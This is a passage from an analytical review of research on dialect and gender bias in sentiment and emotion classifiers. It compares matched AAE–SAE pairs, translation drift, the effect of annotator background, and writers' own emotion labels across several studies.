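DistilBERT labels AAE as negative more often than SAE. The word lists label it negative slightly less often and positive slightly more often, yet they give it a lower mean score. (The paper's text reports 37 more negative and neutral AAE endings for the word lists, but its table implies about eight fewer.)

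The word lists give the two dialects almost equal shares of each label but different mean scores. These results are compatible because the labels record only whether an ending scores above, below or at zero, while the mean also depends on how far from zero it scores. "Neutral" here seems to mean a score of exactly zero, which a word list returns when it contains none of the five words. The scores within the labels must therefore differ in strength. If positive endings averaged the same in both dialects, the negative AAE endings would have to score roughly 0.25 lower than the negative SAE ones. A researcher would have found a bias in the word lists by comparing only means, but not by comparing only labels.

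The table can't show whether a neutral label removes the gap, because the classifier changes along with the label set, from a trained model to word lists. One rough check is to ignore the endings that the word lists label neutral. Of the rest, they label 44.0 per cent of the AAE endings and 45.1 per cent of the SAE endings negative, so there is still no gap against AAE. But DistilBERT's gap could lie entirely in the endings that the word lists label neutral, in which case it would be about 14 points wide among them. To separate the effect of the label set from that of the classifier, someone would have to run one model on these pairs both with and without a neutral label.

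The DistilBERT gap, a net 157 of the 2,019 pairs, is too large to be an accident of sampling. Chance would rarely produce an imbalance that big even if every pair had changed label. Faulty translation is a more serious worry, because Groenwold and colleagues did not require the online workers to know AAE. In a check of 156 pairs, native AAE speakers judged that 90 per cent kept the intent of the original, and people who switch between AAE and SAE judged that 95 per cent did. If the 90 per cent figure is right, about 200 of the 2,019 pairs are faulty. At least 157 of those would have to make the SAE ending look better than the AAE one to account for the gap, which is possible but unlikely.

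The n-word may explain more of the gap. The workers had instructions to replace it but keep other explicit language, so the AAE endings sometimes contain it where the SAE endings do not. In the sentence about the porch, the word did not affect VADER's or TextBlob's score, but Flair's score fell sharply. If the word affects DistilBERT as it did Flair, part of DistilBERT's gap comes from one reclaimed word rather than AAE grammar. The published totals are not detailed enough to calculate how much.

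GPT-2's continuations produced the reverse pattern. The word lists labelled 32.66 per cent of its continuations of AAE tweets negative, against 25.73 per cent for SAE, while DistilBERT's rates were nearly equal (53.84 and 52.25 per cent). These texts are not matched pairs, so GPT-2 may have written more negative text after AAE openings. That would be a bias in GPT-2's output rather than in how a classifier labels it.

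### How often the label changes

The models that Groenwold and colleagues tested are now historical. In 2025, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, applied the matched design to language models that a user can simply prompt. They had GPT-4o-mini translate 5,000 AAE tweets into SAE and asked three other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3-medium and Claude 3 Haiku) to label both versions as positive, neutral or negative. They named their measure Dialectic Group Invariance, or DGI:

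DGI = number of pairs with the same label in both dialects / number of pairs

A model unaffected by dialect would score 1. The three scored 0.79, 0.78 and 0.72, and GPT-4o-mini itself scored 0.79, so between 21 and 28 per cent of tweets changed label. In one tweet, the writer thanks God for waking her and adds "please give me the strength cuz these ppl irking my nerves". Claude 3 Haiku labelled this tweet negative but labelled the version with "getting on my nerves" positive.

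A label can also change because of the translation. If the SAE version is politer or flatter than the original, the classifier may be right to label it differently. This is translation drift, and in the formula it makes the two m's differ again. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) attempts to measure this drift on a larger scale with REAL-AAE, a collection of 17,479 tweets from TwitterAAE. A Gemini model translated each tweet into SAE and then translated the result back into AAE, giving three versions of each. Six models with downloadable weights labelled all three. The researchers also tried to reduce the gap by steering the models' internal activations, as a later section describes.

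Their main measure, conditional DGI, counts only posts that get the same label in both AAE versions:

conditional DGI = Pr(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, a model gives the AAE and SAE versions the same label in 75 cases, so plain DGI is 0.75. It gives the original and round-trip AAE versions the same label in 80 cases. Conditional DGI excludes the other 20 posts because the round trip alone changed their label. The SAE label also matches in 64 of the 80, so conditional DGI is 64/80, or 0.80. The remaining 16 posts kept their label through two translations but have a different one in SAE.

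The real calculation applies a second filter, keeping only posts whose back-translated version sounded like natural AAE to native speakers, who judged 2,000 of the 17,479. Among posts that passed both filters, between 13 and 48 per cent received a different label when the dialect changed, depending on the model. Without the naturalness filter, the range is 11 to 44 per cent. The researchers conclude that translation drift explains little of the original disagreement, since 82 to 95 per cent of it remained.

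The upper end of that range needs a closer look. The third column below shows how often each model changed its label between the two AAE versions. These rates are calculated by comparing two published figures, the rate at which all three labels agree and the conditional DGI without a naturalness filter.

| Model | Label differs, AAE and SAE | Label differs, AAE and back-translated AAE | Label differs, AAE and SAE, after both filters |
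|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 15.1% | about 5% | 13.4% |
| Phi-4 | 18.6% | about 6% | 17.3% |
| Mistral | 20.5% | about 9% | 18.5% |
| Phi-3 | 22.0% | about 3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.9% | about 54% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.2% | about 50% | 47.5% |

For the first four models, rewriting a post within AAE rarely changed the label, and rewriting it in SAE changed the label 10 to 19 points more often. That looks like an effect of dialect. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B, rewriting within AAE changed the label about as often as rewriting in SAE, so most of their inconsistency may have nothing to do with dialect.

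Restricting the count to stable posts doesn't solve this, because an erratic model will sometimes repeat a label by chance. A model that chose among three labels at random would still give the SAE version a different label in two thirds of its "stable" posts. The smaller Llama model that Hassan and colleagues tested reached a DGI of 0.79, so the much larger Llama model's 0.47 may reflect something in how the task was run. The range for the four steadier models, 13 to 21 per cent, is better evidence about dialect than the full range of 13 to 48 per cent.

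### Which way the labels move

DGI measures inconsistency, so it counts a post labelled negative in AAE and positive in SAE the same as the reverse. A classifier with a low DGI could therefore favour AAE. The 2026 audit does not report which dialect the six language models labelled more negatively.

It does report this for another program, a version of the RoBERTa language model trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. That classifier labeled the two versions differently for 3,245 of the 17,479 posts. The SAE version got the more positive label in 2,154 cases and the AAE version in 1,091, a ratio of about two to one. The ratio was higher for complete reversals, with 357 posts labeled negative in AAE and positive in SAE, and 87 labeled the opposite way.

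The effect on the totals is less obvious. The classifier labelled 48.5 per cent of the posts negative in AAE and 46.8 per cent in SAE. It labelled 19.4 per cent positive in AAE and 25.4 per cent in SAE. The disadvantage for AAE posts was mostly that they received fewer positive labels, so counting only negative labels would have missed most of the gap. More than half of the label changes involved posts labelled neutral in AAE, where a small shift in score is enough to cross a cut-off.

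Hassan and colleagues published some of the same counts for their models. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 3,101 AAE tweets negative, and 601 of those became neutral or positive in SAE. With a DGI of 0.79, about 1,050 labels changed in all, so at most about 450 tweets can have become negative in SAE. The model therefore labelled more tweets negative in AAE than in SAE. For Claude 3 Haiku, 198 tweets went from negative in AAE to positive in SAE and 35 went the other way, but another 380 went from positive in AAE to neutral in SAE.

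Hassan and colleagues nevertheless call Llama the most biased of the three and Claude the least, although Claude had the lowest DGI. Their argument relies heavily on how many AAE tweets each model labelled negative or positive, but a model that labels many AAE tweets negative may label just as many SAE tweets negative. They also give the total for Claude's positive labels as 2,054, but the counts they list add up to 1,854. The differences between dialects within each model are better evidence of bias. On balance, these differences disfavour AAE for Llama, while Claude's published counts are too incomplete to show whether it favours either dialect overall.

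### The gap depends on the question

The experiments so far collected one overall label for each text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) instead asked 19 language models separate yes-or-no questions about each text. The models were all available in early 2026 and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in SAE, then made AAE versions by applying nine grammatical features, including habitual "be", absent copula and negative concord. A second experiment kept the dialect the same and changed the name in the introductions, as in "Hi, I'm Tyrone" and "Hi, I'm Wyatt".

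The table gives the average difference in the share of "yes" answers. A gap of −0.774 means the models answered yes 77.4 percentage points less often.

| Is it true of the text or its writer? | AAE minus SAE | Black name minus white name |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | −0.009 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | −0.020 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | +0.031 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | −0.060 |
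| Poor | +0.078 | +0.005 |

Only the question varied between the figures in the AAE column, which all come from the same 15 introductions, so neither the texts nor the models can explain why one gap is ten times as large as another. This is the closest thing in the dialect literature to an experiment on definitions, though it compares different attributes rather than rival definitions of sentiment. If a vague request for "sentiment" leads a model to consider how polished a text sounds, its sentiment scores will reflect part of the very large gap in perceived polish. Asking only about the writer's feelings might reduce that effect.

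Törnberg also asked the models whether messages were angry or toxic, which is closer to sentiment, but only about the 20 messages that all express confrontation or frustration. The models judged the AAE versions angry more often than the SAE versions, by 0.153 on average, and toxic more often, by 0.091. The direction was the same in all 19 models for anger and in 18 for toxicity, although the anger gap was statistically reliable in only nine. The messages had no reference labels, and "angry" may well be the right answer for a frustrated message, so some of the gap could come from anger that the models missed in SAE. Showing that a model wrongly labels AAE as angry requires calm AAE texts. On tweets that Dorn and colleagues had AAE speakers label, the SpanEmo classifier had a false positive rate for anger of 60 per cent for AAE, against 25 per cent for SAE.

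Törnberg argues that no linguistic fact about AAE justifies a penalty. One could reply that the models' judgements of professional tone reflect a convention they have learned correctly, since many employers use "professional" to mean "close to SAE". On that view the prejudice is in the convention, and a model that applies it accurately will still disadvantage people who write in AAE. Llama 4 Maverick rated 94 per cent of the SAE introductions as professional in tone, and none of the AAE ones. A forced choice makes such large differences more likely. The prompt for the name experiment required a yes whenever the statement was more likely true than not, so a moderate change in a model's estimate could flip nearly all its answers.

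The name gaps are much smaller than the dialect gaps, though they also concern authorship, since the person named in each introduction is its writer. Some difference in size is unsurprising, because a name has no bearing on tone and is a weaker signal than a dialect that runs through the whole text. The change of sign on hireability is more puzzling. All 19 models rated AAE writers as less hireable than SAE writers, but all 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names. The advantage for Black names was not reliable in any single model, while the advantage for Arab names was larger, at 0.076, and reliable in 12 models.

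Törnberg suggests that because auditors can easily check for discrimination by name in hiring, developers have trained their models hard against it and overcorrected. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody tested it, for instance by comparing models before and after that training. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that these models favour Black applicants.

The dialect experiment collected 144,402 answers about only 35 pairs of texts, so its figures are precise for those pairs but don't show how the results would differ for other texts. Each batch of ten also mixed the two dialects, which may have widened the gaps. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports such an effect in three language models that rated Groenwold's pairs on 12 traits from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet separately,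 the gap was moderate for how articulate a tweet was and close to zero for determination. When they rated both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average. Some other versions of Llama did not follow this pattern. A company that scores one message at a time may therefore see smaller gaps than one that asks a model to rank a batch.

Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models linked AAE to more negative stereotyped traits than SAE. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) used 260 of Groenwold's pairs in a similar test about housing. The test measured the probability that each of ten models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" or "risky" after a sentence in each dialect. In all ten, the probabilities shifted towards more negative adjectives for AAE. The models were given no sentiment labels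 and no definition of sentiment, so the result supports learned association as a cause. It doesn't show how much the association affects the label when a model is asked to classify sentiment.

### What translation does to a pair

All of these results depend on the two versions meaning the same thing, and translation can change the meaning. In one AAE tweet printed by Hassan and colleagues, the writer tells readers not to be "such a bitch" about things. GPT-4o-mini's SAE version changes this to "so difficult", which is milder, so a less negative label isn't an error. In another tweet, the writer won't sleep until a woman wakes "dat ass up" and calls, which the SAE version shortens to "wakes up". The deleted word wasn't an insult, so a classifier that labels the SAE version less negative has probably misread the AAE. DGI counts the difference in labels as bias in both cases.

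Back-translation catches only some of this. If the milder wording survives the trip back into AAE, the two AAE versions may get different labels, and the post is excluded. But Gemini may put a rude word back because rude words are common in the AAE it was trained on. The two AAE versions then get the same label, the SAE version gets a different one, and the post counts as evidence of bias even though the translator caused the difference. Softening does occur in REAL-AAE, where a tweet dismissing other people's posts as "bull ish" had the phrase changed to "nonsense" in SAE.

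The human checks are less informative than they first appear. The audit describes REAL-AAE as having 91.3 per cent "semantic agreement", which is how often three native AAE speakers, all members of the research team, gave the same answer when asked whether a translation kept the meaning. The share of translations they judged faithful may be higher or lower. The automatic similarity score of 0.95 is also less reassuring than it looks, because it compares the original with the back-translated AAE and leaves out the SAE version.

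Softening makes SAE look more positive, so it would exaggerate a gap against AAE. It could account for some of the 2,154 posts that the tweet classifier labelled more favourably in SAE. It is a weaker explanation for Groenwold's result, because the translators in that study were told to keep explicit language other than the n-word, and DistilBERT still labelled the AAE endings negative more often.

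Törnberg avoided softening by working in the opposite direction, from SAE to AAE. The content stays fixed, and the rules mostly change grammar rather than slang or spelling. But applying nine features wherever the grammar allows may produce text with more of them than any speaker would use, and Törnberg reports no check by AAE speakers. Readers might find such text odd or mocking, and a model could respond to the oddness. On the other hand, REAL-AAE cites earlier work in which artificial AAE understated the effects of the real dialect. It is not possible to tell from 35 pairs which error is larger.

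Asking a language model to write the AAE is no safer. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared AAE from three models with interviews and tweets by people. Llama used habitual "be" only 14 per cent as often as people did. VADER gave a GPT model's sentences an average score of 0.26, against 0.135 for the human ones. The texts were about different things, so the comparison is unmatched, but it suggests that AAE from a model can differ from human AAE in mood as well as in grammar. In the REAL-AAE project, native speakers marked 35 per cent of model-written continuations of 200 AAE posts as exaggerated. The project's back-translated AAE also comes from a model, which is why the naturalness filter matters.

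Studies that translate real AAE into SAE and studies that build AAE from SAE by rule introduce different errors, but both find gaps that mostly disadvantage AAE, so translation errors alone probably don't explain the result. The size of the gap is much less certain. The best pairs for measuring it would be real AAE texts with SAE versions written by people who speak both varieties. In 2023, Deas and colleagues published a small set of 346 AAE texts with SAE counterparts written by AAE speakers, but they used it to study text generation, not sentiment classification.

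## Checking classifiers against speakers' and writers' own labels

Matched pairs can show that a classifier labels two versions of a message differently, but not which label is right. The number of errors depends on whose reading researchers take as correct. A classifier might mark 40 of 100 AAE tweets as angry. If annotators who don't speak AAE see anger in exactly those 40, it has made no errors by their labels. If AAE speakers see anger in only 20 of the 40, and in none of the other 60, then by their labels it has wrongly marked 20 of the 80 tweets that aren't angry, a false positive rate of 25 per cent.

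### Labels for offensive language

An early demonstration came from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied programs that detect offensive language rather than sentiment. It examined sets of tweets that online workers had labelled. In one set, published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017, workers sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The more strongly a tweet's words indicated AAE, according to Blodgett and colleagues' statistical model, the more often workers had labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). There was almost no correlation between AAE and the hate speech label.

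Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels. Among tweets that workers had not called offensive, it labelled 46.3 per cent of those in AAE as offensive, against 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. Both results are possible because workers had called nearly all the AAE tweets in the test data offensive. The classifier's total error rate on AAE was only 5.7 per cent, so tweets without that label made up at most about 12 per cent of the AAE set. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured AAE.

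These tweets were unusual because Davidson's team had found them by searching for terms from a hate speech database. The pattern also appeared in tweets collected without such a search. In the corpus by Blodgett and colleagues, the classifier was more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as white-aligned ones. In a separate collection of tweets by users who had stated their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label African American users' tweets offensive as white users' tweets. This ratio is probably smaller because many of the African American users' tweets were in SAE.

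All the false positive rates above depend on the workers' labels being correct, but the bias may have begun with the workers. To test this, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were asked to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet answered yes 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 per cent for those who saw the dialect and 30.1 per cent for those asked to consider race.

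Information about the writer therefore changed how workers labelled the same tweets. The new labels were not clearly better, because about three quarters of the workers were white, no AAE speakers supplied labels for comparison, and, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some workers may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the extra information. When asked whether a tweet offended them personally, workers given no information about the writer said yes 26.9 per cent of the time, 15.6 percentage points less often than when asked about "anyone". VADER's raters had to choose the score that most other people would choose, which is closer to the "anyone" question.

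### The same classifiers with different annotators

Offensiveness could be a special case, because people disagree about it so much. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) studied sentiment instead. They took 500 short clips of people talking to a camera, mostly reviews, from MOSEI, a standard collection. They recruited 1,034 Americans online and kept the answers of 886. Each annotator rated 30 items from −3 (highly negative) to +3 (highly positive), and each item received about 15 ratings. An item was either a full clip or only its text, sound or silent video. The researchers told annotators to rate the speaker's attitude towards the topic, not their own.

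Older annotators gave slightly more positive ratings, by 0.0045 points per year of age, so a difference of 40 years comes to 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. The annotator's gender shifted ratings by about 0.07 points. Ethnicity had no clear effect of its own, though Ding and colleagues suggest that a sample from several countries might have produced one.

Small shifts can still change a binary label when a rating lies near zero. The researchers tested three trained models against their new labels, varying only the mix of ages and genders among the annotators. One model, MulT, matched 77.8 per cent of the labels from the mix whose labels were most similar to MOSEI's originals, and 72.9 per cent from the mix whose labels were least similar. On 500 clips, that is a difference of about 25 labels.

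The ranking of the models also changed. Against the original labels, a newer model called MAG-XLNet beat MulT by 86.1 per cent to 79.1. When the researchers weighted the new annotators to match the US population, MulT was slightly ahead, by 77.0 to 75.4. Much of MAG-XLNet's advantage seems to have come from better predicting the labels of one particular set of annotators.

The drop of 4.9 points is larger than a developer should expect, because Ding and colleagues searched for the mixes of annotators that gave the highest and lowest agreement. The worst mix may also rely heavily on groups with few raters, whose averages are noisy. MOSEI's original human labels also lost 3.3 points between the two mixes. When Ding and colleagues compared white with non-white annotators, MulT's accuracy was 76.6 per cent on the white annotators' labels and 76.2 per cent on the non-white annotators' labels,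 so ethnicity barely affected how accurate the model appeared on these reviews. That is compatible with the results of Sap and colleagues, because readers' backgrounds should matter most for texts with features that only some readers understand, and the clips were not chosen to contain such features.

### Anger and joy in Los Angeles tweets

Dorn and colleagues let AAE speakers decide what AAE tweets express. They began with 5.8 million tweets sent from Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014, and kept 2.7 million after removing very short tweets and those with links. Fewer than 15 per cent of these reached 0.07 on the dialect density score mentioned earlier, the threshold for counting a tweet as high in AAE features. The researchers therefore drew 875 tweets for labelling, about half from each side of the threshold.

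Eleven or twelve annotators (the paper gives both numbers) rated tweets for seven emotions, marking each emotion as absent, slight or strong. Three of them were African American speakers of AAE, and only these in-group annotators supplied the reference labels for the 406 high-density tweets. The whole group labeled the rest. An emotion counted as present if two annotators marked it as slight or one marked it as strong.

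The reason for this arrangement is that outsiders can misjudge tone. "You're a fool", for instance, may sound like an insult to white readers but often signals banter among African Americans. The in-group annotators agreed with one another about anger more than outsiders did, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.50. This is some evidence that readers can tell from the tweets whether their writers are angry, at least if they know the dialect.

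The researchers tested seven classifiers. Three of them, a word list and small versions of Llama and DeepSeek, agreed with every group of annotators hardly more than chance would predict, so the comparison of error rates covers the other four. SpanEmo and RoBERTa GoEmotions were trained on labelled texts. GPT-4o-mini is a general language model from 2024, and Latimer is built on it. The table shows how often each of the four found anger in tweets that had no anger according to the reference labels.

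| Classifier | High-density rate divided by low-density rate | Rate on all tweets | Rate on low-density tweets | Rate on high-density tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 12% | about 7% | about 21% |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 11% | about 7% | about 18% |
| RoBERTa GoEmotions | 2.3 | 15% | about 10% | about 24% |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | 37% | 25% | 60% |

Dorn and colleagues published separate rates for the two groups only for SpanEmo. The approximate figures for the other three classifiers are calculated from those classifiers' ratios and overall rates. The calculation assumes that about a third of the tweets without anger were high-density, because only that share makes SpanEmo's rates of 25 and 60 per cent combine to its overall rate of 37 per cent.

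GPT-4o-mini has the largest ratio between error rates on high-density and low-density tweets, while SpanEmo has by far the largest difference, at 35 points. GPT-4o-mini rarely labels calm low-density tweets as angry, so an increase of 13 or 14 points nearly triples its rate. SpanEmo does so much more often, so an increase of 35 points only slightly more than doubles its rate. RoBERTa GoEmotions wrongly detects disgust 2.5 times as often in high-density tweets, but its overall rate is 2 per cent, so the difference can only be a couple of points. Choosing a classifier by its anger ratio would favour SpanEmo over GPT-4o-mini, even though SpanEmo wrongly labels about 60 of every 100 calm AAE tweets as angry, compared with about 21 for GPT-4o-mini.

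Joy showed the reverse pattern. GPT-4o-mini missed it four times as often in high-density tweets as in low-density ones, Latimer 3.5 times and SpanEmo 1.8 times. GPT-4o-mini missed only 9 per cent of joyful tweets overall, so it probably missed about 4 or 5 per cent of the low-density ones and 15 to 20 per cent of the high-density ones. GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate for disgust was 2.9 times as high on high-density tweets as on low-density ones. SpanEmo was the only model whose rate for disgust did not rise.

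All these classifiers return named emotions, so replacing a single polarity score with finer labels did not remove the gap. The finer labels do show that the classifiers report too much anger and disgust and too little joy. They also weaken the idea that coarse definitions alone cause the bias. GPT-4o-mini had separate labels for anger and disgust and a prompt asking for the emotions the author intended, so rude words did not have to affect its answer, but it still labeled calm tweets as angry.

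### How far the reference labels can carry the result

The published figures also imply that the reference labels record anger in nearly half of the high-density tweets but only about one in eight of the low-density ones. This follows from SpanEmo's false positive rates, its precision for anger of 0.49 (49 per cent of its anger labels are right) and its recall of 0.91 (it finds 91 per cent of the angry tweets).

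This explains why the problem did not show up in the averages. Across emotions, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.57 on high-density tweets and 0.55 on the whole sample, and SpanEmo's was 0.35 and 0.33. When anger is common in a group of tweets, an anger label is more likely to be correct, even if the classifier often mislabels the calm ones as angry. Precision matters to someone reading a list of tweets that a classifier has marked as angry, but a calm writer who wants to stay off that list has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

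The difference in anger does not necessarily mean that AAE speakers in Los Angeles were angrier. The density score counts profanity, which may have put more heated tweets in the high-density half. Different people also labelled the two halves, and in-group annotators marked more of nearly every emotion, including anger, in both kinds of tweet. Part of the difference may therefore come from the annotators.

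For anger, the use of different annotators more likely narrowed the gap in false positives than created it. In-group annotators see more anger than outsiders do, so a high-density tweet they considered calm is fairly safe to treat as calm. Some low-density tweets counted as calm because outsiders helped to label them, and an in-group annotator might have found anger in them. If a classifier labeled such a tweet angry, the result would be wrongly counted as a false positive, which would raise the low-density rate and lower the ratio of the high-density rate to the low-density rate.

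The results for disgust and joy are less secure because the labels for high-density tweets came only from in-group annotators. Outsiders saw more disgust in these tweets than in-group annotators did, so leaving outsiders out increases the number of false positives for disgust. In-group annotators also marked more joy, which gave the classifiers more joy to miss. Scoring both high-density and low-density tweets against in-group labels alone would remove this problem. In-group annotators labelled the low-density tweets too, but Dorn and colleagues report no such comparison.

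The number of annotators also differed. A single in-group annotator labelled 24 per cent of the high-density tweets, or about 97, and two labelled each of the others. Low-density tweets had 3.4 annotators on average. If one strong mark is enough for an emotion to count as present, a tweet with more annotators has more chances to be labelled angry. But the paper also describes settling labels by majority vote, which would let three annotators who marked anger as mild outvote one who marked it as strong. Having more annotators could therefore raise or lower the number of tweets labelled angry. Relying on a single in-group annotator is less worrying for anger, on which agreement among in-group annotators was high, than for disgust, where their kappa was 0.48.

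Four annotators also co-wrote the paper, and two of its authors speak AAE, so some in-group labels may come from people who knew what the study was testing. Three people cannot represent all AAE speakers, so Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than gold.

SpanEmo's 60 per cent depends on a low cut-off. The model gives each emotion a score, and the researchers counted an emotion as present at 0.05 or above, so a tweet could count as angry even if its anger score was very low. With this cut-off, the model found 95 per cent of the disgust in the sample, but only 12 per cent of its disgust labels were right. A higher cut-off would reduce false positives in both halves and could widen or narrow the difference between them, as the earlier examples showed. The cut-off can't explain the general pattern, though, because GPT-4o-mini and Latimer reply with a list of emotions and have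 no cut-off.

### Swear words, Latimer and neighbourhoods

Dorn and colleagues calculated how strongly each dialect feature predicted the labels of each annotator and classifier. For outsiders, the strongest predictor was the n-word, with an average coefficient of 0.29, compared with 0.17 for in-group annotators. For the classifiers, it was the uses of "ass" described earlier, at 0.24, compared with 0.21 for outsiders and 0.17 for in-group annotators. The strongest predictor for in-group annotators was completive "done" (0.29), which is not rude.

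This fits the idea that outsiders and classifiers react to rude words whose tone AAE speakers can judge from context, but it is far from a complete explanation. The averages include only statistically reliable coefficients, and those for the in-group come from three people. Together, the features explained only 27 per cent of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, 20 per cent in the in-group annotators' and 17 per cent in GPT-4o-mini's. Yet GPT-4o-mini, whose anger labels the features explained least, had the largest anger ratio. The paper does not give error rates for high-density tweets without profanity, which would help to show how much the rude words contribute.

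Latimer offers a partial test of whether more varied training data helps, because its makers trained it further on material such as oral histories, folk tales and grassroots publications. Its ratios were lower than GPT-4o-mini's: 2.6 instead of 2.8 for anger, 2.3 instead of 2.9 for disgust, and 3.5 instead of 4 for missed joy. Dorn and colleagues conclude that inclusive training makes a model fairer.

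The figures give weak support for that. On the roughly 215 high-density tweets without anger, the improvement is about five fewer false alarms. For disgust, the ratio fell, but the overall false positive rate rose slightly, from 15 to 16 per cent. If the two halves contributed about equally, both models wrongly labelled about 22 or 23 per cent of high-density tweets as disgust, and Latimer's ratio was better only because it made more mistakes on low-density ones. Latimer's overall F1 was also slightly lower, at 0.56 against 0.59.

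The researchers ran the cheaper classifiers on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with neighbourhood census figures. Neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents had more predicted anger (a median correlation of 0.27 across classifiers) and slightly less predicted joy (−0.10). Those with a larger share of white residents had less predicted anger (−0.51) and more predicted joy (0.27).

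Because these tweets are unmatched, real differences in mood may contribute to the correlations. The in-group annotators found anger more often in high-density tweets, so an accurate classifier might also report more of it in neighbourhoods where people use more AAE. However, the small Llama and DeepSeek models also predicted more anger in Black neighbourhoods, although their labels for the hand-labelled sample matched human readings hardly better than chance. This suggests classifier error, because these models can't have been tracking real anger very closely. A social scientist who mapped the mood of Los Angeles with any of these tools would have got a map showing more anger in Black neighbourhoods, and could not have told from it why.

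### When writers label their own words

An in-group annotator is still reading someone else's tweet, and readers' labels often differ from writers' own. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own reports of their emotions in service conversations with the labels of three outside annotators. Average agreement was about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' own reports. The models predicted how positive or negative speakers felt moderately well, scoring about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. They could not predict how calm or excited speakers felt.

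Li and colleagues collected posts that their writers had labelled for emotion, and the results suggest why readers go wrong. Readers did best when a post named its feeling, using words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its writer had labelled as love, excitement and optimism. Reddit comments were hard to read without the surrounding conversation. Some writers also called a post neutral when its wording sounded emotional. A first-party label can be careless or guarded, and nobody can check it against the feeling itself.

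The combined votes of five language models from 2023 and 2024 matched the writers' own labels more closely than human annotators did. The models' F1 score was 0.40, against 0.32 for annotators who resembled the writer in age, gender and race. The models scored higher because they named more of the emotions that writers had marked, but the emotions they named were correct no more often than those named by these annotators. Giving the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

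Li and colleagues matched annotators to writers by these traits together, and had too few participants to test the effect of race separately. Dorn and colleagues chose annotators who spoke the dialect, a more specific qualification. But the Los Angeles error rates measure how often a classifier disagrees with fluent readers, and it may disagree with the writers themselves more or less often.

### Errors on men's and women's texts

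Large-scale first-party labels exist for one comparison between groups of writers, men and women. TalkLife, a social media platform for sharing emotional experiences, asks users to tag each post with a mood. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million of these posts, written between 2011 and 2019 by about 147,000 people who had given their gender as male or female. They chose 16 mood tags, such as lonely, furious and excited, and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative. The tags and groupings made 23 categories, so with 18 classifiers they had 414 combinations to test.

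The researchers counted two kinds of error. In a valence error, the classifier reverses the polarity, such as by labeling a post tagged "lonely" as positive. In a salience error, it misses the feeling and returns "neutral". Before the analysis, the researchers had registered their plan for nine of the classifiers, including VADER. Men's posts had reliably more valence errors in all 18 combinations of these classifiers with positive or negative sentiment, in 43 of 45 combinations with the five emotions, and in 115 of 144 with the mood tags. Women's posts did not have reliably more in any combination. Nine language models, which were not part of the registered plan, also made more errors on men's posts. These were fairly small models with downloadable weights, which the researchers could run without sending private posts to a company.

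Smirnov and colleagues found the largest gender gap, by their measure of practical effect, in posts tagged excited, furious or lonely, and the smallest in those tagged annoyed, frustrated or angry. A classifier's count of lonely posts would therefore tend to miss more of the men's posts than of the women's.

Human readers had the same difficulty. In an older dataset, people whose gender was on record described events that had made them feel a particular emotion, and five annotators guessed the emotion from descriptions with its name removed. Smirnov and colleagues found that the guesses were wrong for 27.8 per cent of men's descriptions and 23.6 per cent of women's. The annotators did not know the writers' gender, so they can't have been applying a stereotype to a name, and neither can the classifiers.

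The researchers suspected that annotators misread men and that classifiers then learn from the faulty labels. An older experiment suggests that mislabeling is not the only reason classifiers do worse on men's text. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, trained classifiers to predict the star ratings that British reviewers had given English hotels and restaurants. Because the reviewers chose the ratings themselves, no annotator could misread them. Each set contained equal numbers of reviews at every rating. For three-star hotels, when the classifiers were trained on 4,000 reviews by both genders, their predictions correlated at about 0.78 with women's ratings and 0.76 with men's.

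A shortage of men's writing did not cause this difference either. When Thelwall trained only on men's reviews, the correlation for men was still at most 0.76, while the correlation for women was at least about 0.775 whichever gender wrote the training reviews. The simplest explanation is that the men's reviews contained less evidence of how much the writers had liked the hotel. The difference is small, and Thelwall guessed gender from first names, which meant discarding about 70 per cent of the data. But the difference is in the same direction as in the TalkLife results, which came from much newer classifiers and a very different kind of text.

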